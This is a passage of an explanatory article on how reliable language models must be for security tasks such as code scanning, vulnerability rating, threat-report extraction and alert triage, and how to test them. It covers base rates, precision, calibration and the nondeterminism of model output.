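# Relying on language models to find vulnerabilities and detect threats: how reliable they must be and how to test them first

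## What are language models asked to do in security work?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing and code to produce text in reply to text. People who defend computer systems use these models for work that consists mostly of reading source code, lists of known flaws, reports about attackers, and the records that computers keep of their own activity. A person or another program then acts on the answer, as when a programmer decides whether to repair a piece of code or an analyst decides whether to open an investigation or close the case.

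### A web shop and its alerts

Take a small online shop where customers who have logged in can search their own past orders. The shop's program pastes whatever the customer types into a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. When Maria searches for a lamp, the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'maria' AND product = 'lamp'`

The apostrophes mark where her text begins and ends. Suppose she types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` instead. Her extra apostrophe ends the text early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command:

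`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'maria' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'`

Since 'a' always equals 'a', every row now satisfies the condition, and Maria gets every customer's orders. This weakness is usually called SQL injection. The example follows one in *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. In other programs, SQL injection lets an attacker delete data or log in as somebody else without a password. The usual fix is to send the database the command and the customer's text separately.

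The search box has a vulnerability. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that somebody could exploit or trigger. Two catalogues with similar names cover the subject. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of mistake, here CWE-89, and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each such vulnerability has one record, so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw. The home-made search box has no CVE number because nobody outside the shop has heard of it, but the shop's payment plug-in, which thousands of other shops also run, may well have several.

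The shop's web server keeps a log, a file that records each request on one line, with the time, the sender's network address, the page and the text of the search. A log-search system, or SIEM (security information and event management), gathers the logs of the server, the database and the staff's laptops in one place and applies rules to them. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice that something may be wrong. A rule that matches any search containing an apostrophe would raise an alert for Maria's attack, and another for a customer who wants a book by O'Reilly. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, has to tell the two apart.

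### Five tasks

To find flaws in code, a language model is given source code, which may be one function, one file or everything a company has written. It returns findings, each of which gives a place in the code, a type of mistake and an explanation, for instance that a certain line of the order page pastes a customer's text into an SQL command. A developer then confirms the flaw and repairs it, or spends time investigating one that does not exist. If the model misses a flaw in the shop's search box, the shop probably goes live with it. Long before language models, this job was done by static analysers (SAST, or static application security testing), which are rule-based programs that look for flaws in source code without running it and give the same output each time. One rule might follow text from a search field to a database command and report every route on which nothing neutralises it.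 Such a general rule does not specify who should see which orders. Security teams hope that a language model can infer such things from names, comments and the surrounding code.

Rating a known vulnerability means turning its CVE record, often a few sentences long, into a set of labels. For years the shop could take these labels from the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how an analyst reads the references in the record, searches the web for more, picks a CWE type, works out a severity score if the record lacks one, and lists the affected products and versions. A second experienced person then checks the result. The score, CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), runs from 0 to 10, and in its current versions 9.0 or higher counts as critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk. NIST's analysts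 score only the innate features of a flaw, so the shop need not rush to fix a 9.8 in a plug-in it has removed. When information is missing, the analysts assume the worst case, so a vulnerability with no published details gets a 10.0.

NIST can no longer keep up with this work, even though its staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, it has given priority to vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those already under attack, in software that federal agencies use, and in a defined set of critical software. It labels the rest "lowest priority" and leaves them for later. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter supplied one. A company that wants labels for the remaining vulnerabilities has to rely on the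 submitter's, produce its own, or try a language model. Companies use these labels to decide what to fix first, so a score that is too low can leave a dangerous vulnerability open for months, and one that is too high takes staff away from more urgent work.

Extracting facts from threat reports is a reading task. After a break-in, a security company may publish a long account of who did it, by what methods and through which flaws. Such information is called threat intelligence. The SOC wants a short list of the CVE numbers, malicious network addresses, group names and entries from ATT&CK, MITRE's numbered list of attacker techniques. Maria's trick comes under T1190, which MITRE classes as a way of first getting into a system. MITRE's page for that technique, *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), lists Agrius, a group that tried to exploit CVE-2018-13379 in FortiOS devices and also used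 SQL injection. A model that reads a report on Agrius should return those facts and no others.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, measures how well models do this reading. The model receives a report as page images and must pick every correct answer from as many as six options. Some questions concern attackers whom the report never names. In practice, the extracted facts go straight into other work. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 68% of respondents apply threat intelligence to incident response, 61% to threat hunting and 50% to managing vulnerabilities. If the model leaves out a technique, nobody may write the rule that would have caught it, and a network address the model invents could end up on a block list and shut out a paying customer.

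Triage is deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it on for fuller investigation. The model gets the alert and some context, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason and sometimes a priority. It should dismiss the alert for the O'Reilly search, where the stray apostrophe only broke the command and the database returned an error. It should immediately pass on the alert for `lamp' OR 'a'='a`, which returned forty thousand orders. Passing an alert on takes an analyst's time, but nobody usually looks again at one that has been dismissed. Without a model, many other alerts would get no verdict, because nobody looks at them at all. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large companies get more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations.

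Hunting starts from an analyst's suspicion, say that somebody has been copying customer data, rather than from an alert. The analyst searches the logs for signs of it and finds either a handful of events that deserve investigation or nothing. Teams hunt because some attackers trigger few detection rules. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes attackers who "live off the land", using the legitimate tools already on the machine, so each step resembles ordinary administration. When a hunt finds something, the team investigates and may write a new rule. In Crowley's survey, 63% of respondents said that evidence from hunts triggers a response from their SOC, compared with 86% for alerts from laptops and servers. An empty result is harder to act on, since it may mean that there was no intruder or that the model missed one. Deason and colleagues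 test a related skill by giving models the log of what a malicious program did on an isolated machine (which processes it started, which files it wrote, which addresses it contacted) and asking questions about its behaviour.

### Single calls and agents

A model takes in and produces tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. English prose needs roughly four tokens for every three words, and code and network addresses usually need more. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. If each line of the shop's log is 100 tokens, a one-million-token window holds 10,000 lines. A busy site can write that many in minutes, so somebody has to choose which lines to give the model.

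To write its answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Sampling means picking the token at random in proportion to these probabilities, or to an adjusted version of them. It is one reason the same alert can get "dismiss" one day and "pass on" the next.

In a single call, the model receives one prompt, such as an alert with ten log lines and an instruction, and returns one answer without being able to retrieve more logs. An agent runs the model in a loop with tools, so it can gather more evidence before answering. Given Maria's alert, an agent might first query the SIEM for other requests from her address. The result goes back into the model's context window, and the agent might then check how many rows the database returned, look up the address in a threat-intelligence feed, and finally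 give a verdict. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades systems from level 0, a fixed response to one request, to level 4, where the system plans, acts and learns continuously. It rates level 4 as very high risk and hard to audit. An agent can recover from a poor first guess by gathering evidence, but it can also make an error at any step and build on it.

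The harness is the software around the model. It includes the prompt, the tools, the selection of files or log lines, and any steps that check the answer. Two products that use the same model can perform quite differently because their harnesses differ, so a score for the model alone is not enough to judge how well either product works.

### How widely teams use them

Estimates of how many security teams use AI agents depend heavily on the question asked. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported an October survey by the threat-intelligence firm Flashpoint, in which 25% of security teams actively use agents for defence, 20% run a closed pilot, 35% are considering adoption within two years and 20% have no plans. The agents mostly retrieve information and rank alerts, but some block network addresses by themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance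 published much higher figures from a 2026 survey by the vendor Darktrace, in which 67% of security professionals said that their organisation's security tools include agentic AI. Generative AI, which includes language models, plays a role in 77% of organisations' tooling. Much of the gap between the surveys probably comes from companies that have bought products with AI features but whose security teams have not put agents to work.

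Crowley's survey of 444 respondents found a similar split between having the tools and organising work around them. About 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, a category that also covers older statistical detectors, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. CIO Dive reported a 2026 survey of 649 practitioners in which 62% of organisations had adopted some form of AI, but 44% called the technology effective on its own in the SOC. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a finding by the testing company Cobalt that the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for code and system testing had dropped by 20 percentage points, to 9%. Vendors ran or paid for most of these surveys.

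### Four outcomes and three rates

A yes-or-no verdict has four possible outcomes. Suppose the shop's model triages 1,000 alerts, and a careful investigation later shows that 100 were real attacks and 900 were harmless.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes it on | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| Model dismisses it | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 875 |
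| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the model reports, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its findings that are real, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of findings that are false, which here is 45 of 125, or 36%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 5% even though more than a third of the findings that reach the shop's analysts are false. Precision also falls when attacks become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

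The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that teams may come to rely on a system's alerts and so overlook the threats it misses (false negatives). It also warns that too many false positives cause "alert fatigue", in which staff miss real attacks or respond to them late. It considers this second problem more common.

The same counting works for the other tasks with some adjustment. When a model extracts techniques from a threat report, each technique it lists is a finding, and recall is the share of the techniques in the report that it lists. A severity score isn't a yes-or-no answer, so a test has to measure how far it is from the right score or whether it falls in the right band. In code, one harmless item could be a line, a function or a whole file, and the false-positive rate changes with the choice. Precision avoids that problem because it requires only checking each finding. Recall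 requires a reference set, which is a list of the correct answers, and nobody has a complete one for a real company's code or logs.

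## How reliable does a security tool need to be?

How reliable a security tool needs to be depends on how rare attacks are and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Rarity matters more than most people expect. The shop's model had a precision of 64% when one alert in ten was a real attack. Attacks are far rarer in most alert queues, and the same model would have much lower precision there.

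### Why most findings are false when attacks are rare

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's 99% accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

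The same problem affects intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of attack. Axelsson assumes a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits such a system.

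The general formula needs only the base rate (b), the recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F):

precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)

A large company might get 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of which are attacks. A model with 95% recall would flag an average of 9.5 of those attacks a day. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would also flag about 500 of the 9,990 harmless alerts, so its precision would be just under 2%. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to review each flagged alert, a day's alerts would take 170 hours to review, which is a full shift for 21 people.

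| False-positive rate | False findings a day | Precision | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.9% | 170 |
| 1% | 100 | 8.7% | 36 |
| 0.095% | 9.5 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 3.5 |

Better recall hardly improves precision here. A model that caught all ten attacks would still have a precision of 2.0%. For precision to reach 50%, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.095%, more than fifty times lower.

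Published test scores need the same conversion, because most tests contain a far higher share of attacks than a real queue does. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, one agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but raised a false alarm on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). At those rates, the company would get about 2,700 false findings a day, and precision would be 0.4%. According to the paper, experienced human analysts wrongly flag 20–30% of harmless cases, so they would need an equally well-filtered queue.

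*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a group of agents that check one another's work. The group wrongly flagged about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts as attacks, and its precision was about 95%. But 18% of the alerts in that test were attacks. With one attack per 1,000 alerts, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%.

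### Why published false-alarm figures run from 40% to 99%

Companies seldom let outsiders count their alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement, from 115 million network alerts raised between 2018 and 2022 at the SOC of an American supercomputing centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack, a tenth of the base rate in the example above.

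At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, nearly all of them automated scans for a way in. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched something that had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the centre had paid for. Nobody could explain the remaining 24%. The centre could correctly report that 99.99% of its alerts are false if it counts only successful attacks as real, or that 49% are false if it counts only the benign triggers as false. The centre runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, and the data leave out alerts from individual machines, so other SOCs will have a different mix.

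The well-known 99% false-positive rate is much weaker evidence. It comes from one of 21 practitioners interviewed at seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The researchers attribute most of these "false positives" to benign triggers. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the SQL injection alarm because "drop table" is also the SQL command for deleting a table of data. In a separate survey, one analyst said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat and another said 50 in 200, which makes 99% and 75% false.

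The figure of about 40% has even weaker support. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, write that 40–45% of companies' alerts are false positives and cite two industry reports. One of these, Orca Security's *2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report* (2022), is a vendor's survey of 813 IT decision makers and did not measure the share of alerts that were false. Instead, 43% of the respondents said that more than 40% of their cloud alerts were false. At some point, the share of respondents seems to have been mistaken for a share of alerts. Other papers repeat figures from other surveys, such as 20–32% in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) and 51% or 60–80% in *Cutting the Fuse* (2025).

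These numbers also come from different points in the process. A detection tool's raw output contains more noise than the combined alarms a SIEM builds from it, which contain more than the cases an analyst has already filtered. To know what precision to expect, a company therefore has to count attacks in the queue the model will read, using one definition of an attack throughout.

### What false findings do to the people who check them

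Axelsson guessed that staff would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, but had no experiments from computer security to support this. Layman and Roden later ran one with volunteers from a university campus (*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, 2023). Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

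The second group took about 40% longer. Median precision fell from 80% to 33%, though the base rate again explains much of that fall, this time in people's decisions. The share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups, at 74% and 76%, and the share of real attacks that participants caught did not differ significantly. However, the session lasted only an hour, and the more worrying effects of alert fatigue would take months of false alarms to appear.

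Experienced staff make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations center (SOC) judged real alarms from their own workplace and were right in 83% of cases. Passing an alert to a person reduces the chance of missing a threat but doesn't remove it.

### When the tool closes alerts by itself

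The mistakes discussed so far waste an analyst's time. Misses matter more if the model closes alerts and nobody looks at them again. At 95% recall, the company's model closes one real attack alert every two days, or about 180 a year. These misses are also hard to notice, because the model closes about 9,490 alerts a day and 99.995% of them are harmless. A supervisor who rechecked 100 closed alerts every day would find a missed attack about twice a year.

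The model needs a recall of 99.7% to miss no more than one attack alert a month, and 99.97% to miss no more than one a year. The company would need to test it on thousands of known attacks to show that it had reached 99.97%.

A model can miss an alert and still catch the attack, because one attack may raise many alerts. One break-in at the supercomputing centre set off 1,101, and a model would have to dismiss all of them to miss it. But 1,069 of them were of one type, and a model that misreads one of those may well misread the rest. Another case raised only one alert, so dismissing that alert would have meant missing the attack. For four of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues traced, the network monitor raised no relevant alert, so even perfect triage of its alerts would have missed them.

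Tsegai and colleagues argue that a system should need stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. They tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, in five common set-ups and found no such caution. The set-ups dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, and four of them retrieved fewer records, on average, before dismissing an alert than before passing one on.

The researchers' own system closes an alert only if it finds evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts. The test was easier than it may seem, though, because 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. A simple filter that flagged every alert from those two rules and no others would have missed only 2.2%, with no false findings.

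### When should a person look at an alert?

Some alerts deserve an analyst's time even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a review costs C, a missed attack costs M, and the alert has a probability p of being an attack. Closing it costs p × M on average. Reviewing it costs C, whether or not it turns out to be an attack. A person should therefore look when p × M is greater than C, which means when

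p > C ÷ M

If a 20-minute review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $10,000 on average, the threshold for reviewing an alert is a 0.2% chance that it is an attack. At a 1% chance, the expected loss from ignoring the alert is $100, so it is worth spending $20 to check. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $10, and the company should close the alert without a review.

By this rule, the model with 2% precision is worth having. Reviewing its 509 daily findings costs about $10,000 and catches attacks that would have cost $95,000. A company may still insist on 50% precision because it doesn't have the 21 analysts needed or fears that analysts will stop paying attention. Where analysts don't have time to review every alert, the cost of a review also includes losses from attacks they miss in the alerts left unread.

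The rule also shows when a model may close alerts without human review. Each alert that the company's model closes has about a 0.005% chance of being an attack, so closing it has an expected loss of about 53 cents. But if a miss costs $1 million, the threshold drops to 0.002%, and a person should review even the alerts the model would close. With the same false-positive rate, the model would need a recall of about 98% before it could close alerts unaided.

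*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, C ÷ (C + M), because it counts the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless. If a miss costs ten times as much as a review, this gives a threshold of 9.1% instead of 10%. With the much larger ratios above, the difference is negligible. If reviewers recognise only 83% of the attacks they see, a review prevents less harm, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.24%.

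### Calibration

The rule works only if p is right. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the alerts it rates at 10% turn out to be attacks, about 80% of those it rates at 80%, and so on. Suppose it rates five alerts like this:

| Alert | Stated probability of attack | What it was | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Attack | 0.04 |
| 2 | 80% | Harmless | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10% | Harmless | 0.01 |
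| 4 | 10% | Harmless | 0.01 |
| 5 | 10% | Attack | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probability a model assigns to an event and how often the event happens. One of the two alerts rated at 80% was an attack, a gap of 30 percentage points. One of the three rated at 10% was an attack, a gap of 23 points. Weighting each gap by the number of alerts gives (2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.23) ÷ 5, or about 0.26. With more data, testers usually group similar probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Many also compare the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right.

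The Brier score is the average of the squared errors in the last column, where an attack counts as 1 and a harmless alert as 0. Here it is 0.30, and a perfect model would score 0. Unlike ECE, it reflects whether the model can tell attacks from harmless alerts. A model that rated all five alerts at 40% would have an ECE of zero, because two of the five were attacks, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Its Brier score would be 0.24, which is better than the first model's 0.30 because the first model's confident mistakes raised its score more than its correct answers lowered it.

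A small calibration error can make the escalation rule fail. Suppose the company's ten daily attacks are all among 1,000 alerts that the model rates at 0.1%, so the true probability for that group is 1%. With a threshold of 0.2%, the rule closes all 1,000 alerts, which saves $20,000 in reviews but loses $100,000 to attacks. Yet the mistake adds less than 0.001 to the ECE for the day's 10,000 alerts. The opposite error is also expensive, because if the model never gives a probability below 1%, the rule sends every alert to a person. The model needs to be well calibrated near the threshold, and an average over all alerts can hide errors there.

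Engineers can often correct a model's scores by comparing them with the outcomes of past alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for two older statistical classifiers, not language models, and report a large fall in the cost of errors. However, their simulation escalated alerts above a threshold of 70% for raw scores and 9.1% for corrected ones, so at least some of the improvement must come from the lower threshold.

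### What each task demands

A tool that acts on its own has to be right more often than one that advises a person, who may catch its mistakes. Which error matters most depends on the action. Closing an alert requires very high recall, while blocking an account or disconnecting a server requires very high precision. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, give 99% as an example of the confidence a fully automated response needs to avoid disabling something important, and they add that this requirement often makes full automation impractical. A 99% threshold makes sense if a wrong action does 99 times as much harm as a right one prevents.

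Microsoft's system therefore recommends actions to analysts. In internal tests, its recommendations had 99% precision but only 62% recall, a reasonable trade-off when people still handle the incidents for which it makes no recommendation.

Consistency also matters more when a tool acts automatically. An analyst can ask a model the same question twice and compare the answers, but an automatic system usually acts on the first one. Even a small change in a severity score can matter, because going from 8.9 to 9.0 makes a vulnerability "critical" and may bring its repair deadline forward by weeks.

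Few of these requirements have an agreed numerical threshold. The triage percentages below come from the worked example, the 99% figure comes from Freitas and Gharib, and the other entries are based on who is left to catch a mistake.

| Task and role | Recall | Precision | Consistency | Factual accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding flaws in code:** advises a developer | Moderate if other checks remain | High enough that developers keep reading | Moderate; repeat runs may find more | Right place and cause | Useful for ordering findings |
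| Blocks or approves a release | Very high if approval replaces review | High; false findings stop work | Same code, same verdict | Right place and cause | Needed at the blocking threshold |
| **Rating vulnerabilities:** suggests labels | Few dangerous flaws rated too low | Few minor flaws rated too high | Same severity band | Right product, version and weakness | Should mark doubtful ratings |
| Sets repair deadlines | Almost no critical flaw below the cut-off | High; urgent repairs are costly | Same deadline each time | Same, with no person checking | Needed near the cut-off |
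| **Reading threat reports:** drafts a list | High; omissions are hard to spot | Moderate if someone checks the report | Mostly the same items | Every item traceable to the report | Useful for choosing what to check |
| Feeds a block list | Moderate | Very high; errors shut out customers | Same addresses each time | No invented or altered addresses | Needed for each address |
| **Triage:** ranks alerts that people will read | Moderate | As low as staff time allows | Roughly the same order | Cited log lines must exist | Correct order matters most |
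| Closes alerts unaided | 98% to 99.97% | As low as staff time allows | Same alert, same verdict | Must not treat missing data as proof of safety | Accurate at well below 1% |
| **Hunting:** suggests leads | Moderate if analysts also search | Low is tolerable for a handful of leads | Moderate; varied searches can help | Cited events must exist | Useful for ordering leads |
| Ends the hunt or isolates a machine | Very high before ending a hunt | About 99% before isolating a machine | Same evidence, same action | Correct machine, account and time | Needed for both decisions |

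## Does a model give the same answer twice?

A language model often gives different answers to the same input, even with settings meant to prevent this. Repeating the input tests only one kind of consistency, though. The shop's developers would also want the verdict on their search page to stay the same after somebody renames a variable, because the name doesn't affect how the page works. Agreement between models is separate, since two models can each give the same answer every time and still contradict each other.

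### Why answers change

The most familiar cause is sampling. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use the example of a customer-support agent that is choosing its next step. The model gives looking up the order a score of 2.5, passing the case to a person 1.35, asking for details 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. Software then turns each score, z, into a probability that depends on a setting called the temperature, T:

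probability = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all the options)

At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order in 64% of runs and passes the case on in 20%. It looks up the order in 87% of runs at a temperature of 0.5 and in 45% at a temperature of 2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually just takes the highest-scoring token every time.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

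A model can give different answers to the same input because of rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, it calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and work on them in parallel. Thinking Machines found that results usually vary because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, and not because the parts finish in a random order, as people often assume. The same calculation on the same chip normally gives the same result, but a busy server uses larger batches and may divide the sums differently, which changes the last digits of the scores. A verdict on an alert can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that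 moment.

The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. With this change, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A company that runs its own model can choose to make the change, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't.

These tiny changes affect the output only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small model made when prompts were run alone and in a batch of 32. The top choice changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of choices with the narrowest gap between the two highest scores. But if each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have a 43% chance of at least one change, and everything after the changed token could differ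 too.

Input length also affected repeatability. In another of their tests, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half the steps when inputs were 384 tokens long, but at none when they were 512. A team that tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that its model was repeatable.

Small differences in output have larger effects when the model is an agent, because the agent acts on its output. One changed token might lead an agent investigating Maria's alert to search the last hour of logs instead of the last day and miss an earlier attack. The evidence can also change between runs, as new log lines arrive or a threat-intelligence feed fails to respond.

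Finally, a provider may change a model without telling its customers. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a tiny request every hour to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities behind the one-token replies. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anybody can download them. One provider told the researchers it makes changes regularly but would not give details. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one the provider now serves.

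The harness can also change. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium. The company later said this was one of three changes that led to complaints about worse answers. Customers who used the models directly through its API were unaffected.

### What repeated scans find

Snyk, which sells the static analyser Snyk Code, has published a detailed test of repeated scanning, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026). Five configurations of Claude models scanned each of ten small JavaScript projects five times with the same prompt, for a total of 250 scans. Snyk Code did another 50.

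Snyk Code also supplied the reference set of 44 findings, so it scored 100% by definition, and a model was penalised for reporting a real flaw that Snyk Code had missed. Snyk has an obvious interest in a test that guarantees its own product a perfect score. The paper acknowledges this and describes the scores as agreement with Snyk Code, not accuracy. The test is more useful as a measure of repeatability.

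| Claude configuration | Reference findings matched | Matched in all five scans | Extra findings | Extra, in one scan only | Extra, in all five scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 | 5 |
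| Total | 158 | 134 | 161 | 80 | 22 |

When a model matched a reference finding, it usually did so in all five scans (134 of 158). But about half of the findings outside the reference set (80 of 161) appeared in only one scan. Two developers who scan the same code could therefore get noticeably different lists.

Snyk's counting method may explain part of that contrast. A model only had to name the right type of flaw to match a reference finding, but extra findings counted as the same only if their type, file and line all matched. If a model reported the same extra flaw on line 40 in the first scan and line 41 in the second, Snyk may have counted two unstable findings.

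Models detect real flaws less consistently in larger projects. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 CVEs in established software such as OpenSSL and curl. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability detection and originally found all 95. In 62% of the cases where a model found a CVE at all, it missed the same CVE in at least one of four identical scans. Snyk's matched findings were much steadier, probably in part because its small projects contained many familiar flaws.

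In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) used six models to look for one known flaw in each of four plug-ins for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. They ran each model three times with each of five prompts. A result counted as consistent if the model found the flaw all three times or missed it all three times. Consistency ranged from 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for two Qwen models.

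One of those models, Qwen 3.5, found the known flaw in exactly 35% of cases in every round, even though half of its individual results changed from one round to another. Reporting only the average would have made the model look stable.

### Consistent but wrong answers

One of Snyk's test projects contains a function called `dbQuery()`. The program pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, as Maria's shop does, and passes the result to this function. But `dbQuery()` only prints the command and returns an empty list. It never contacts a database, so SQL injection is impossible. The models still reported SQL injection in all 25 scans.

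They also reported SQL injection in all 25 scans of another project, and this time they were probably right. That program pastes an item's number into a real database command that deletes the item. Snyk Code had missed the flaw, and Tal and colleagues describe the miss as a likely gap in their own product. The scans therefore agreed perfectly on both a false finding and one that was probably real, so somebody has to look at what the function does to tell them apart.

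Models can miss a flaw just as consistently. In the WordPress study, no model found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plug-in in any of 90 attempts. The flaw lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. The plug-in neutralises dangerous characters but then alters the text again, which can undo the protection. Neef and colleagues read the models' reasoning logs and found that models that examined this code noticed the neutralising step and wrongly concluded that an attack was impossible. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to ignore it.

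Those 90 misses raised the consistency scores, because each model failed with all five prompts in every round. Without that plug-in, the two Qwen models' consistency falls from 50% to 33%.

### How many scans are enough?

If a model finds a flaw with probability p in each scan, and the scans are independent, the chance of missing it in all n scans is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each scan has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, five independent scans would all miss it only 3.1% of the time. But nobody knows that chance for a flaw nobody has found. Suppose half the flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of being found in each scan, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, but the chance of missing a randomly chosen flaw five times is (0.1⁵ + 0.9⁵) ÷ 2, or about 30%, because the extra scans mostly find the easy flaws again.

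*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, an AISLE study presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured this effect. It ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 CVEs, 25,000 trials in total. Its statistical model lets the detection probability vary around its expected value according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. How widely the probability varies is described by a number called κ (kappa), which is about 6.8 in the study.

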